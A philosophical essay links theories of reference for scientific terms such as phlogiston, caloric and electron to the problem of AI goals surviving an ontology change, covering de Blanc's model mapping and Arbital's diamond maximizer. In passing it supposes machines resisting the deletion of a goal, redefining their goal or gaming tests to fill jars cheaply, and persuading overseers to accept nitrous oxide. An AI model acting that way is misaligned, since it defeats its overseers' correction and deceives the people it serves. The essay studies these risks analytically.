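On Kitcher's account, the reference of "dephlogisticated air" can vary within a single machine. The engineers wrote the goal in words, "fill these jars with dephlogisticated air", and also as a test in the program, which counts jars of air that hold next to no phlogiston. Suppose they had collected some gas from heated calx, seen a mouse thrive in it, and wanted more. The best explanation of the written goal then involves that gas, so its token of the term refers to oxygen. The test in the program depends on a quantity of phlogiston as the old theory describes it, and there is no such quantity. Only the written goal still refers to something after the change of theory, although the engineers thought both expressed the same goal.

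A token that fails to refer is useful here because the machine can notice the mismatch. It could then stop relying on the test, propose oxygen based on the written goal, and ask whether that is right. Each token still has at most one referent, so the machine never has to average over candidates as it might with Field's "mass", but it does have to work out which tokens to trust.

The machine also produces tokens when it copies the goal into a plan. If it copies the engineers' words so as to mean what they meant, the copies have the same referent. If it restates the goal in the terms of its current model, the restatement may refer to something else. Since a reference potential can change piece by piece, a machine that always works from its latest restatement could end up with a goal that has nothing in common with the original. Going back to the engineers' words and records each time would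 be safer.

If those records didn't mention the mouse or the calx, the machine might have two equally good explanations of the goal. But engineers, unlike Priestley's interpreters, can state in advance which intention should take priority. They could write, "We mean the gas that comes off the calx. If our account of it proves wrong, drop the account." They don't have to foresee the discovery of oxygen to write this, so the objection from hindsight doesn't apply. The qua problem remains, because the note doesn't specify whether ozone counts.

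A similar note is harder to write for "keep the mass in this chamber low". Priestley's definition did not fit what was in his vessel, but everything the engineers weighed had both rest mass and relativistic mass.

### From what a term refers to, to what the machine does

Even if everyone agrees that the written goal refers to oxygen, it doesn't follow that the machine will pursue oxygen. Bishop and Stich found a similar gap in what they call the *flight to reference*, an inference that philosophers often make. The philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that some term does or doesn't refer, and then concludes something about what exists or what is true.

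One of their examples is the dispute over whether beliefs exist. Eliminative materialists say they don't. They argue that our everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong, so on a description theory "belief" refers to nothing. William Lycan accepted that much of the everyday theory might be wrong but concluded that beliefs exist, because he preferred a causal-historical theory, on which "belief" probably refers to some inner state that we have misdescribed.

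Both arguments need the principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept this principle, because a relation between words and things that violated it would not be reference. But the two sides have described different relations, which can't both satisfy the principle, and neither side has shown that its own relation does. A *deflationary* theory, which says that principles like this are all there is to know about reference, doesn't have to argue for the principle separately. But it can show that "belief" refers to something only by first showing that there are beliefs.

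Kitcher's answer to Laudan's list of successful but false theories has the same structure. He held that terms for the parts of a theory that did the explaining, such as "light wave", often referred to real things. The ether, which was supposed to carry the waves, seemed necessary but explained little. To infer "Priestley's sentence was true" from "this token refers to oxygen", he needs a principle linking them. Roughly, a sentence that ascribes a property to something is true if and only if its subject term refers to a thing with that property. Bishop and Stich again accept the principle but ask why we should think Kitcher's complicated relation satisfies it. If reference always worked by description, Priestley's sentence would not be true.

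Kitcher suggested a reply that compares interpreters to the astronomers who discovered Neptune. The astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, then inferred where it would appear in the sky. Interpreters similarly infer a referent from what a speaker does, then infer that the speaker's sentence is true. Bishop and Stich answered that the astronomers had extremely well-confirmed theories to support both steps, while Kitcher had no such theory to support the step from reference to truth.

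One can partly meet their demand by checking clear cases, since any theory on which "pig" failed to refer to pigs would be wrong. But the serious theories all get these cases right and differ over "dephlogisticated air", where we have no independent check. Mallon, Machery, Stich and colleagues later used experimental findings to attack arguments from theories of reference.

The inference about the machine also needs a linking principle, that an agent pursues whatever its goal term refers to. Unlike the principles about belief and truth, this one is not obvious, and a machine that treats a missing entry for phlogiston as zero violates it. We could make it true by definition by letting a goal term refer to whatever the agent works to bring about. But then, in a machine that fills its jars with nitrogen, "dephlogisticated air" would refer to nitrogen, and the engineers' calx and mouse would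 be no evidence against that. If we keep Kitcher's definition, the calx and the mouse are evidence about what the term refers to, but we need other evidence about what the machine will do.

An engineer can predict the machine's behaviour by reading its program. A theory of reference helps with this only if someone builds the theory into the machine. For example, an engineer could program the machine to read the engineers' notebook, apply Kitcher's rule, and collect the gas that the rule selects. If the machine misread a page, it would fill the jars with the wrong gas, even though the goal still referred to oxygen.

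## Causal descriptivism, from 1980 to 2026

Kitcher held that some uses of a word refer by description and others by causal contact. Other philosophers required both for every use. Their view, *causal descriptivism*, is that a scientific term refers to whatever causes certain phenomena in roughly the way its users describe. Much of the interest in this view comes from Laudan's 1981 list.

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan attacked the realist claim that a theory's success is good evidence that its central terms refer. He named twelve theories that had succeeded in their day although, as far as we can now tell, their central terms referred to nothing. They include theories of the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric, and the optical ether, the medium in which physicists thought light waves travelled. Some of the successes were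 impressive. For example, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied that the shadow of a disc has a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot. Laudan also gave examples of unsuccessful theories whose central terms do refer. Eighteenth-century chemists had so little success with atoms that most of them gave up the idea, although atoms exist.

The older accounts of reference gave realists no good answer. On a strict description theory, the list of terms that fail to refer should be much longer, because it should include Bohr's "electron". On a purely causal theory, the list is nearly empty, because even "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. Cummiskey (1992) pointed out in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* that the causal theory rescues the realist claim only by making it trivial. If the terms of every theory refer, reference does not set the good theories apart. Realists needed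 a rule under which "phlogiston" fails to refer and "electron" succeeds, and the engineers need one too.

### Causes with a description attached

A year before Laudan's list, *Fixing the Reference of Theoretical Terms* (Nola 1980) argued that "whatever causes these effects" is not a proper way to define a term. People have to use some theoretical beliefs to fix what a new term refers to, and scientists may later discover that nothing fits those beliefs. Nola's examples of such failures are "phlogiston" and William Gilbert's "electric effluvia".

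Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, supports this with a story that resembles one of Enç's. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning his teacup is broken. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has inferred something about the culprit from tooth marks or footprints. A machine with the goal "keep Snowwhite out of the garden" would be in the same position and couldn't tell whether to build a fence against rabbits or a roof against hail.

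Stathis Psillos put the two conditions into a formula in 2012:

R(x) = x causes phenomena φ, and D(x)

t refers to x if and only if R(x)

Here D(x) describes how x brings the phenomena about. For "phlogiston", φ is burning, and to fit D a substance must be part of the combustible body and cause burning as it leaves. Oxygen helps to cause burning, but not by leaving the body, and nothing else fits D either, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. For "electron", φ could be the behaviour of cathode rays, which cross an evacuated glass tube and bend near a magnet. In 1897 Thomson attributed the rays to negatively charged particles with a mass-to-charge ratio about 1/1,400 that of a charged hydrogen atom. Electrons do carry negative charge and make up the rays.

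They don't have quite that ratio, though. The present figure is about 1,840. If D includes Thomson's number, nothing satisfies it, and "electron" fails to refer, as "phlogiston" does. If D requires only that the ratio be far smaller than hydrogen's, "electron" does refer. If D includes almost nothing, the term may refer to the wrong cause, since the magnet also helps bend the rays.

Psillos regarded the size of D as the most serious problem for his account. He answered that scientists generally take care to attach enough description to a term to single out one thing, but not so much that the term refers to nothing after a change of theory. Hao doubts that this care is enough. The physicists who first experimented on electrons were confident that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, and a fixed mass and charge. Quantum mechanics contradicts the claim about position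 and momentum, and later physics has made even the fixed mass and charge controversial.

Cummiskey had tried to make D flexible. Following Richard Boyd, he suggested that scientists often introduce a term with a metaphor that they expect later research to fill in. They said that bodies held caloric as a sponge holds water, and that the ether was like a liquid without being one. The metaphor limits how wrong scientists can be about a thing while still referring to it. Cummiskey judges whether the metaphor has worked by separating success in accounting for the phenomena from success in working out what the thing is. Caloric theorists accounted well for melting, boiling and thermal expansion, but they never got further with the nature of the fluid, and the conversion of work into heat showed that heat is not a conserved substance. This is a sensible way to read the history, but it relies on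 knowing how a research programme turned out, so nobody could have applied it to "caloric" in 1780.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Scientific Realism*, Psillos answers Laudan by separating the claims that produced a theory's successes from the rest. If those claims survive in later science, realists can give up the others. A claim counts as essential to a prediction if the theory's other claims don't yield the prediction without it and no other available hypothesis could replace it, leaving aside hypotheses invented just for the purpose. One of his main examples is the calculation of the speed of sound by Pierre-Simon Laplace, a caloric theorist.

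Newton's formula for the speed of sound in air is √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure and ρ the density. At 0 °C and ordinary pressure, P is 101,325 pascals and ρ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, so the formula gives 280 metres per second, but the true speed is about 331. Newton had assumed that air stays at the same temperature while a sound wave squeezes it, so a 1% rise in density would raise the pressure by 1%. Laplace realised that the squeezing is too quick for heat to escape, so the air warms and the pressure rises by about 1.4%. The corrected formula is √(γP/ρ), where γ is the heat needed to warm the air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air, γ is about 1.4, which gives a speed of 331 metres per second.

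Did the calculation depend on caloric? Laplace thought that air contains some caloric in a latent form, which doesn't affect a thermometer, and that compression forces part of it out. Psillos replies that the prediction needed only the claim that no heat enters or leaves the air during the compression. The algebra supports him. Let c_v and c_p be the heat needed to warm a gram of air by one degree at constant volume and at constant pressure. When the pressure and density of the air change by small amounts dP and dρ, the heat that enters each gram at temperature T is

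c_v T (dP/P) − c_p T (dρ/ρ)

If no heat enters, this is zero, so dP/P = (c_p/c_v)(dρ/ρ) = γ(dρ/ρ). This is Laplace's correction, and it does not depend on whether heat is a fluid.

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang disagreed in 2003. He argued that beliefs about caloric as a material substance, which scientists later rejected, were central to the theory's successes. Laplace used latent caloric to explain why air warms when compressed. Without it, he would have had an equation and the fact that compression warms air, but no explanation of why the equation applied to compression.

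Psillos seems right about what the prediction follows from, and Chang about why a physicist of the time would have trusted it. But the algebra alone can't establish Psillos's case for realism, because he also claims that scientists at the time could tell which parts of their theory were responsible for its success. He says that Lavoisier and Laplace were suspicious of the material fluid and trusted the laws. If Chang is right, they relied on the fluid more than Psillos allows.

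The dispute also affects whether "caloric" refers to anything. If D describes caloric as an indestructible fluid of fine particles, the word refers to nothing. If the fluid was idle and we remove it from D, what remains is roughly "whatever passes from hotter bodies to colder ones and warms them", and energy fits that description. Psillos accepts that "caloric" fails to refer but thinks that "luminiferous ether" plausibly refers to the electromagnetic field. He has historical reasons for treating the two terms differently, but the formula alone doesn't require it.

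A machine could run part of Psillos's test on its own old theory. It could delete the claim that phlogiston exists, keep the rest, and check which of the theory's successful predictions still follow. The prediction that the gas from heated calx makes a candle burn brightly would remain as a rule of experience. The machine couldn't fully check whether some other hypothesis might have replaced a claim, because it can try only the hypotheses it has thought of.

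### Keeping to the range where a theory is accurate

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, objects that Psillos's account can make reference too easy. Maxwell took the ether to be mechanical and made of fine particles, but the electromagnetic field has neither property. If we drop those properties so that "ether" can refer to the field, the remaining properties may fit other things equally well, such as a background spacetime containing photons.

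Rivat's repair is to limit D to the range of conditions over which a theory is accurate. A term refers only to something that one can specify within that range, and only descriptions that concern that range help to fix the referent. In the early 1910s Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils, and some bounced back. Rutherford could use the particles' energy to calculate a minimum mass and a maximum radius for whatever they had hit. So "atomic nucleus" referred to a small, massive charge at the centre of the atom. Treating the nucleus as a point didn't help to fix the referent, because the experiments couldn't probe distances that short.

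Hao applies this to the electron. In a cloud chamber, charged particles leave trails of droplets in a vapour. Suppose that such a trail locates an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the electron's momentum is then uncertain by at least 5 × 10⁻³¹ kilogram metres per second. A fast electron from radioactive decay can have a billion times that much momentum, so for such experiments "it has a definite position and momentum" is as good as true and can stay in D.

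The speaker doesn't need to know the theory's exact limits, let alone what will replace it. Sometimes the theory and the data are enough for an estimate. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration g. To allow for unknown physics, Rivat adds correction terms:

acceleration = −g(1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …)

Here z is the height and z₀ is an unknown distance at which the law breaks down. Without further information, it is reasonable to assume that the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are close to 1 in size. If measurements up to one kilometre show no error as large as one part in a thousand, z₀ is probably more than about 1,000 kilometres. This estimate does not depend on Newton's theory, which later confirmed it by showing that z₀ is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 kilometres, and that a₁ is −2.

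On this account, "phlogiston" fails to refer because chemists described it too specifically. They had good evidence that burning bodies exchange something with the air, but no independent test of the claim that bodies give phlogiston off. Rivat thinks the term "principle of combustion" could have referred to what was exchanged if chemists had left open which way it moved. Hao points out that the account has trouble with "dephlogisticated air". Priestley used the term to refer to oxygen, even though his theory of why the gas was good to breathe was wrong, with no range in which it was accurate.

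To use Rivat's idea in a goal, the engineers would store the range in which their physics has been tested along with the words. Suppose they write "keep the mass in this chamber low" and add that their physics has passed tests at speeds up to a kilometre per second, with a balance that detects differences of one part in a million. At that speed, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about six parts in a trillion, so the machine needn't choose between them within the range. A body moving at 0.8c is far outside the range, and the machine could recognise this without settling what "mass" means at such speeds, then stop and ask. It would also have a reason not to chill the gas, since doing so would reduce the mass by only 27 billionths of a gram per kilogram, which is too little for the balance to detect.

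This works only if the program treats such small differences as ties. But if the machine ignores every increase of less than one part in a million, it could let in about 700,000 specks, one after another, and double the mass. To prevent this, it would have to compare each state with the original one. A stored range also rules out harmless new cases. The engineers had tested only gas from heated calx, so a strict reading of the range would stop the machine from making oxygen in any better way.

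### Putting the experiment into the description

Physicists in the early twentieth century couldn't say how later theories would limit their own, but they knew how to build a cloud chamber. Hao therefore divides D into two parts. The first lists the properties through which the thing produces the phenomena, such as carrying negative charge. The second describes the surrounding conditions and gives instructions for the experiment, down to "pour some isopropyl alcohol into a clear-sided container". According to present physics, a chamber built from the old instructions will still detect electrons, although much of the old theory has been abandoned.

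On this account, whoever introduces the term has to know both parts, though they can supply the instructions by pointing at an apparatus they understand. The instructions may include details that turn out not to matter, such as the chamber being in the northern hemisphere. Priestley meets the requirement because he knew how to get the gas from mercuric oxide and reported that it was "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning.

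Chemists could also repeat the experiments associated with phlogiston, so instructions alone would make reference too easy again. Hao relies on the list of properties to exclude phlogiston, because nothing leaves a burning body in the way that phlogiston was supposed to, however carefully we specify the conditions. This is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Hao allows electrons to count as having definite positions on the grounds that they *appear* to have them in a cloud chamber, and something certainly appears to leave a log burning in an open grate. Hao answers that the appearance has to match a description that omits only negligible effects. That seems right, but we need a later theory to determine which effects are negligible, so a speaker can know the instructions without knowing whether the term refers.

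This is a smaller problem for a machine, because it has the later theory by the time it needs the answer. The greater risk with a stored procedure is that the machine will pursue the test result and neglect what the test is for. Suppose the engineers of 1780 store their procedure for dephlogisticated air: heat the red calx, collect the gas, lower a lit candle into it and look for a bright flame. They could turn this into a goal in at least three ways, and the table shows which actions would satisfy each.

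| What the machine does | Goal: the test gives a bright flame | Goal: the gas in the jar makes the flame bright | Goal: the jar holds the gas that made the engineers' flame bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the jar with gas from heated calx | met | met | met |
| Fills the jar with nitrogen and replaces the candle with a firework | met | not met | not met |
| Fills the jar with nitrous oxide | met | met | not met |

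A firework burns in nitrogen because its saltpetre supplies the oxygen. Requiring the gas to cause the flame rules out this case but still allows nitrous oxide, in which patients would suffocate. Only the last goal excludes both, because it uses the engineers' candle test once to identify the gas and then refers to that gas whether or not anyone repeats the test.

Hao's account supports this last version, for reasons unrelated to machines. Nola had noticed that his own theory has an odd consequence. If scientists use a power to fix what a term refers to, it seems to become true by definition that the thing has that power. Hao replies that the description only helps the speaker to get the thing in mind. After that, the meaning of the term is the thing alone, and later speakers can use the term without knowing about the original experiment.

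The engineers would still have to specify which cause they meant, because the wick, the wax and the person who lit the candle all helped to make the flame bright. They would have to include in the list of properties that the cause is the gas in the jar and that it is good to breathe, which rules out ozone. The machine can only estimate what a jar holds, using tests that can go wrong. But fooling a test would not help it achieve the last goal, so it has a reason to keep its tests accurate.

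Discarding the description creates a problem, however. Physicists named the "beta particles" that come from radioactive decay before they learned that these were electrons, and Hao holds that the two terms have had the same meaning all along. If the meaning is just the referent, a machine whose goal is "keep beta particles out of this box" has to keep electrons out, and every ordinary object contains electrons. But the machine's engineers were worried about fast particles from decaying atoms. Defining "beta particle" as "electron from radioactive decay" would avoid this problem, but it would keep part of the original description in the meaning.

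### Letting later scientists decide

If Lavoisier's false belief that oxygen produces all acids was part of D, his word "oxygen" referred to nothing. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* (2024), avoid this result because they hold that a term refers to whatever uniquely fits the core description that a relevant later theory attaches to it. Later scientists must share some descriptions with the earlier speakers, such as "the substance that this experiment produces", and their core description must explain the properties in those shared descriptions. A later theory is relevant if the people who hold it are disposed to treat the old word and their own as names for the same thing.

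On this account, Thomson's "electron" refers to electrons because today's physicists take him to have been talking about them, share some of his descriptions (such as negative charge), and can explain why those descriptions hold. It was enough for Thomson to believe some things that later physicists would keep. He didn't have to know how accurate his theory was or which of his claims were essential.

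A drawback of this approach is that what a word referred to can depend on later choices. People in the eighteenth century identified gold as the metal that dissolves only in aqua regia, a mixture of acids, but platinum also fits that description. Defenders of the approach say that if chemists had decided to call platinum "gold" as well, earlier uses of "gold" would have referred to both metals. Reinikainen objected in 2022 that, on such views, an old word meant whatever later speakers think it meant. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that later speakers can still be wrong, because their own core description may be false or they may be mistaken about what the earlier speaker did. For example, if Lavoisier's experiment hadn't isolated oxygen, chemists who identified his "oxygen" with theirs because of that experiment would have been wrong.

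Hao objects that the account has no causal link between a term and the phenomena, so it can't distinguish things scientists have found from things they have only proposed. When Murray Gell-Mann introduced quarks in 1964, no particular experiment pointed to them. Hao thinks "quark" then referred to whatever exactly fitted his description, if anything did, and that its reference became fixed causally only after experiments in the late 1960s. An engineer who wrote a goal about quarks in 1964 would have had no procedure to store.

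A goal can also be written to depend on what later scientists conclude, as in "fill these jars with whatever chemists come to recognise as what we now call dephlogisticated air". By 1800 this would have served the engineers well, since most chemists accepted that Priestley's gas was oxygen, but in 1780 the machine could only have guessed what chemists would conclude. Iikawa and Sasaki regard all reference to natural kinds as provisional, so on their view the answer might change again.

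Iikawa and Sasaki let the intentions of later speakers determine which shared descriptions matter. Because the machine revises its own chemistry, it may count as one of those speakers unless the engineers say otherwise. If it found nitrous oxide cheaper to make, it could keep "a candle burns in it with unusual vigour", drop "it comes from heated calx", and conclude that the engineers had been talking about nitrous oxide. Chemists had little to gain from such a choice, but a machine that scores itself by the number of full jars would benefit from it. The engineers could prevent this by naming the people whose judgement counts and excluding the machine. The machine might then find that the easiest way to fill the jars was to persuade those people to accept nitrous oxide.

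## The first AI versions of the problem, 2001 to 2016

Engineers who doubt that they can state a goal correctly could have the machine treat their statement as a guess. Yudkowsky (2001) proposed such a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, ten years before de Blanc wrote about ontological crises. He wanted a "Friendly" AI, one that benefits people and doesn't harm them. The AI would store descriptions of Friendliness, each with a probability, and treat them as hypotheses about something outside itself. He called this *external reference semantics*.

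### A goal the machine could be wrong about

If the imagined machine of 1780 aimed to produce whatever its memory lists under "dephlogisticated air", it could succeed by changing the entry to nitrogen. If it aimed to produce air with almost no phlogiston, changing the entry wouldn't help, but it would have a reason to stop the engineers from correcting the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI with three goals predicts that if its programmers delete one, its future self will achieve only the other two, so it prevents the deletion.

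Under Yudkowsky's design, the machine would aim to produce dephlogisticated air, and would treat "air with next to no phlogiston" as a description of it that is probably right. It would accept corrections because they are evidence about what its target is. If the description has a 90% chance of being right and a jar has a 90% chance of fitting it, the jar has an 81% chance of holding the target.

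The programmers' remarks count as evidence. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve a Friendly action 80% of the time and to approve an unfriendly one by mistake 1% of the time. If they approve, its confidence rises to

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 99.86%

Even silence from the programmers raises the probability that an action is harmless to 95%, because they are more likely to speak up about harmful actions. But Yudkowsky warned that calling a number a probability doesn't make it one. A machine that merely adjusted the strength of its goals whenever it received approval would in effect be aiming for approval.

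This design resembles the causal-historical theory of reference. The word keeps its referent while the descriptions change, and the AI relies on people who know the referent better than it does, as most of us rely on experts to test for gold. The programmers' verdicts on particular actions serve as samples and foils. It is less clear what the chain of reference starts from, because nobody has a sample of Friendliness to point at, as the engineers of 1780 could point at a gas in a vessel.

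The AI also trusts its programmers largely because they told it to. Yudkowsky thought this circularity was harmless as long as the programmers are in fact reliable, but he worried about "philosophical crises", in which a discovery invalidates almost everything they taught. Lavoisier's chemistry would be such a discovery. If the engineers had told the machine which jars were good and why, the new chemistry would make their theory worthless, but their judgments about the jars would still pick out oxygen.

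### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc looked for a method that works from the two models alone. His models have a finite number of states that the agent can't observe directly. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The available actions and readings stay the same when the model changes, so they can be used to relate the old model to the new one.

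In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function U gives the right end a value of 1 and the other squares 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The method has four steps.

1. Write each model as a set of tables. For an action a, T₀ᵃ gives the probability of moving from each old state to each other old state, and T₁ᵃ does the same for the new states. A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of the readings.
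2. Introduce a map φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a return map, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.
3. Choose the two maps so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. To imitate a move in the new model, translate the new state into old states, make the move there, and translate back.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, which de Blanc writes as U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

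For the third step, he measures mismatch with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to what P says will happen. The maps should make this total as small as possible:

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. It settled on several different solutions, and he kept the best.

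| New square | Corresponding old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But the imitation is far from exact. Moving right from the middle square leads to square 4. Making the same move through the old model with de Blanc's maps leads to square 4 with a probability of only 36%, and to square 5 with a probability of 50%.

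De Blanc's method is closest to Lewis's repaired description theory among the philosophical accounts, and it supplies the measure of nearness that Lewis lacked. The middle square corresponds about equally to two old squares, which resembles Field's partial denotation, except that Field's account had no weights.

The measure depends on what the agent can do, though. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.8c responds to a push from behind as a 4.63 kg body would in Newton's physics, and to a push from the side as a 1.67 kg body would. Two machines that share both the old theory and the new one could therefore translate "mass" differently because their arms push in different directions, and neither would translate it as rest mass.

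One objection to the method is that the search for φ may be unnecessary. Scientists who change theories usually learn at the same time how the new theory relates to the old one. Relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities that approaches Newton's rule at low speeds.

Another objection is that the translated goal may be too coarse. Suppose an agent thinks there are ten positions on a line, wants to be as far right as possible, and discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. If φ sends each small position to the large one that contains it, U′ gives all the small positions within a large one the same value, so an agent in the last large position has no reason to go to the very end. De Blanc's maps can avoid some of this coarseness because they use probabilities. If the old goal had given the four squares values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new squares would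 get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. But many other utility functions would agree with the old one on average, and the designer needs further preferences to choose among them, such as a preference for smooth or simple functions. These preferences matter even more if the agent discovers something the old model left out altogether. For example, an agent that avoids risks with one resource has no instructions about risks with a newly discovered one.

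De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

### When the old term matched nothing

The method works surprisingly well for "dephlogisticated air". In both models, heating calx produces a gas in which a candle burns brightly. The gas is air with little phlogiston in the old model and oxygen in the new one. De Blanc required that the names of the states make no difference, so if the models agree about what follows from each action, φ pairs oxygen with dephlogisticated air. The machine goes on heating calx, although its new model has no phlogiston.

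The case is different when the old term played no part in any successful prediction. In Paris around 1780, the physician Franz Mesmer seated patients around tubs that he claimed were charged with a magnetic fluid. A royal commission that included Lavoisier and Benjamin Franklin concluded in 1784 that no such fluid existed. A machine might have the goal of keeping such a tub charged. In its old model, the tub is either charged or uncharged, the two states look the same, passing a hand over the tub charges it, and waiting changes nothing. Its new model contains only a tub of water.

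The map φ has to treat the tub of water as charged with some probability q and as uncharged with probability 1 − q. The old model makes four predictions, one for each state and action. Three of them are that the tub will be charged, and one is that it will be uncharged. The mismatch is therefore

−3 ln q − ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.75. So the machine values the plain tub of water at 0.75, whatever it does. It has no reason to wave at the tub, which is sensible, but it also gets no sign that its goal refers to nothing.

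The leftover mismatch doesn't show whether a translation is right. Averaged over the moves that the two models predict, it is about 0.37 for the tub and 0.38 for the corridor, although the translation gave the right answer only for the corridor. Because φ must assign every new state to some mixture of old ones, a term can't fail to refer under this method. Critics found the same fault in simple versions of the causal theory.

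### The diamond maximizer

The corridor is easy to judge because nearly everyone agrees on the answer, and *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject usually choose such examples. Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety, uses another in *Ontology identification problem* to show how hard it is to get even an obvious answer out of a program. The example is a *diamond maximizer*, an imagined agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

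Arbital begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every program that could be producing its sensor data. Even if one of these programs contains a detailed model of the world, there is no general way to find the diamonds in that model. Engineers could tell the agent to make its webcam show diamonds, but the agent could do that with pictures of diamonds.

Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a hypothetical agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Every carbon atom in its models carries the label 6, so a short program can identify diamond by counting the 6s bound to exactly four other 6s. The program works in any universe the agent can consider, but the real universe isn't one of them. When the agent sees evidence for nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is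 simulating that physics and controlling its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer.

The same thing happens if the agent can believe in nuclear physics but its utility function gives every nuclear universe the same value, c. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it lives in such a universe. Those universes then add 0.999c to the expected utility of every action, so they don't affect the choice, and the agent chooses entirely by what its actions would do in the 0.1% case that it lives in a non-nuclear universe.

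AIXI-atomic follows a strict description theory of reference, so its term "carbon" refers to nothing, because nothing made of protons satisfies its definition. A machine whose goal term refers to nothing is indifferent between its actions only if it is certain that the term has no referent. Otherwise, improbable worlds in which the old theory is true determine what it does. This might be harmless for the machine of 1780, because heating calx is still the way to get dephlogisticated air in a world with phlogiston, but the diamond maximizer might do anything.

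People would solve the problem by deciding that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has a formula for it. It also predicts that the problem will arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

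### Looking for carbon in an unfamiliar model

The first suggestion on Arbital is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that people can read, such as networks of causes and effects. The best hypothesis might then already contain a category for diamond. But the simplest network might represent a computer that simulates the environment, and the diamonds would again be hard to find in it.

If the model is readable, a program can search it for something that fits a description. Arbital's example is an object made of six Xs near six Ys and six Zs, which shares Xs with four similar objects arranged in a tetrahedron. The search doesn't depend on what the model calls carbon, so the program can repeat it after every change to the model. This is Lewis's method of replacing theoretical terms with variables, and it has the weakness of the strict description theory. If the Xs, Ys and Zs are electrons, protons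 and neutrons, the description fits only carbon with six neutrons. About one carbon atom in a hundred has seven. A program that applied the description literally would reject these atoms and their neighbours, and would count only about 95% of an ordinary diamond as diamond.

Arbital raises the case of carbon-14, which has eight neutrons but forms the same bonds as other carbon. The discovery of neutrons doesn't determine whether a diamond maximizer should value carbon-14. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees once we know which parts of a human mind they share. Anyone who redefines a valued category in terms of its parts decides such cases, perhaps without noticing.

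The agent could instead identify diamonds as the causes of certain labelled pictures. This is the causal theory, and it brings back the qua problem, since the camera and the lighting also caused the pictures. Arbital adds a stranger difficulty, which it credits to Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could simulate many agents with exactly the same sensor data as ours. If our agent took that possibility seriously, it might conclude that the simulation was the most probable cause of its pictures.

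Either search may find several candidates. Arbital suggests that the agent then ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the candidates. But "programmer" is also a term in the agent's model. If the model described programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, the agent may be unable to find any.

A commenter on Arbital replied that an agent would have to learn what a programmer is from experience, and could use the same method again after changing its physics. The commenter thought the problem came largely from the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, but still thought it hard to get an agent to care about the real world at all. The objection is convincing when the term is "programmer", because the agent can keep talking to programmers while its physics changes. It helps less with phlogiston, because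 a method for learning words from experience also needs a rule for deciding when a word turns out to refer to nothing.

### Rescuing the goal, or keeping the old model

In 2016 Yudkowsky applied the question to human values in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and that nothing they valued exists, or they could decide that the motion is heat and value it as they valued warmth. He recommends the second course as a default, so that people who learn that X consists of Y would care about Y as they cared about X.

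He then supposes that these people had adopted the caloric theory and come to believe that the fluid was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they could value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, or they could stop caring about warmth. Or they could go back to the feeling they had before the theory and attach it to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky prefers the last option, because the belief about the fluid rested on a factual mistake.

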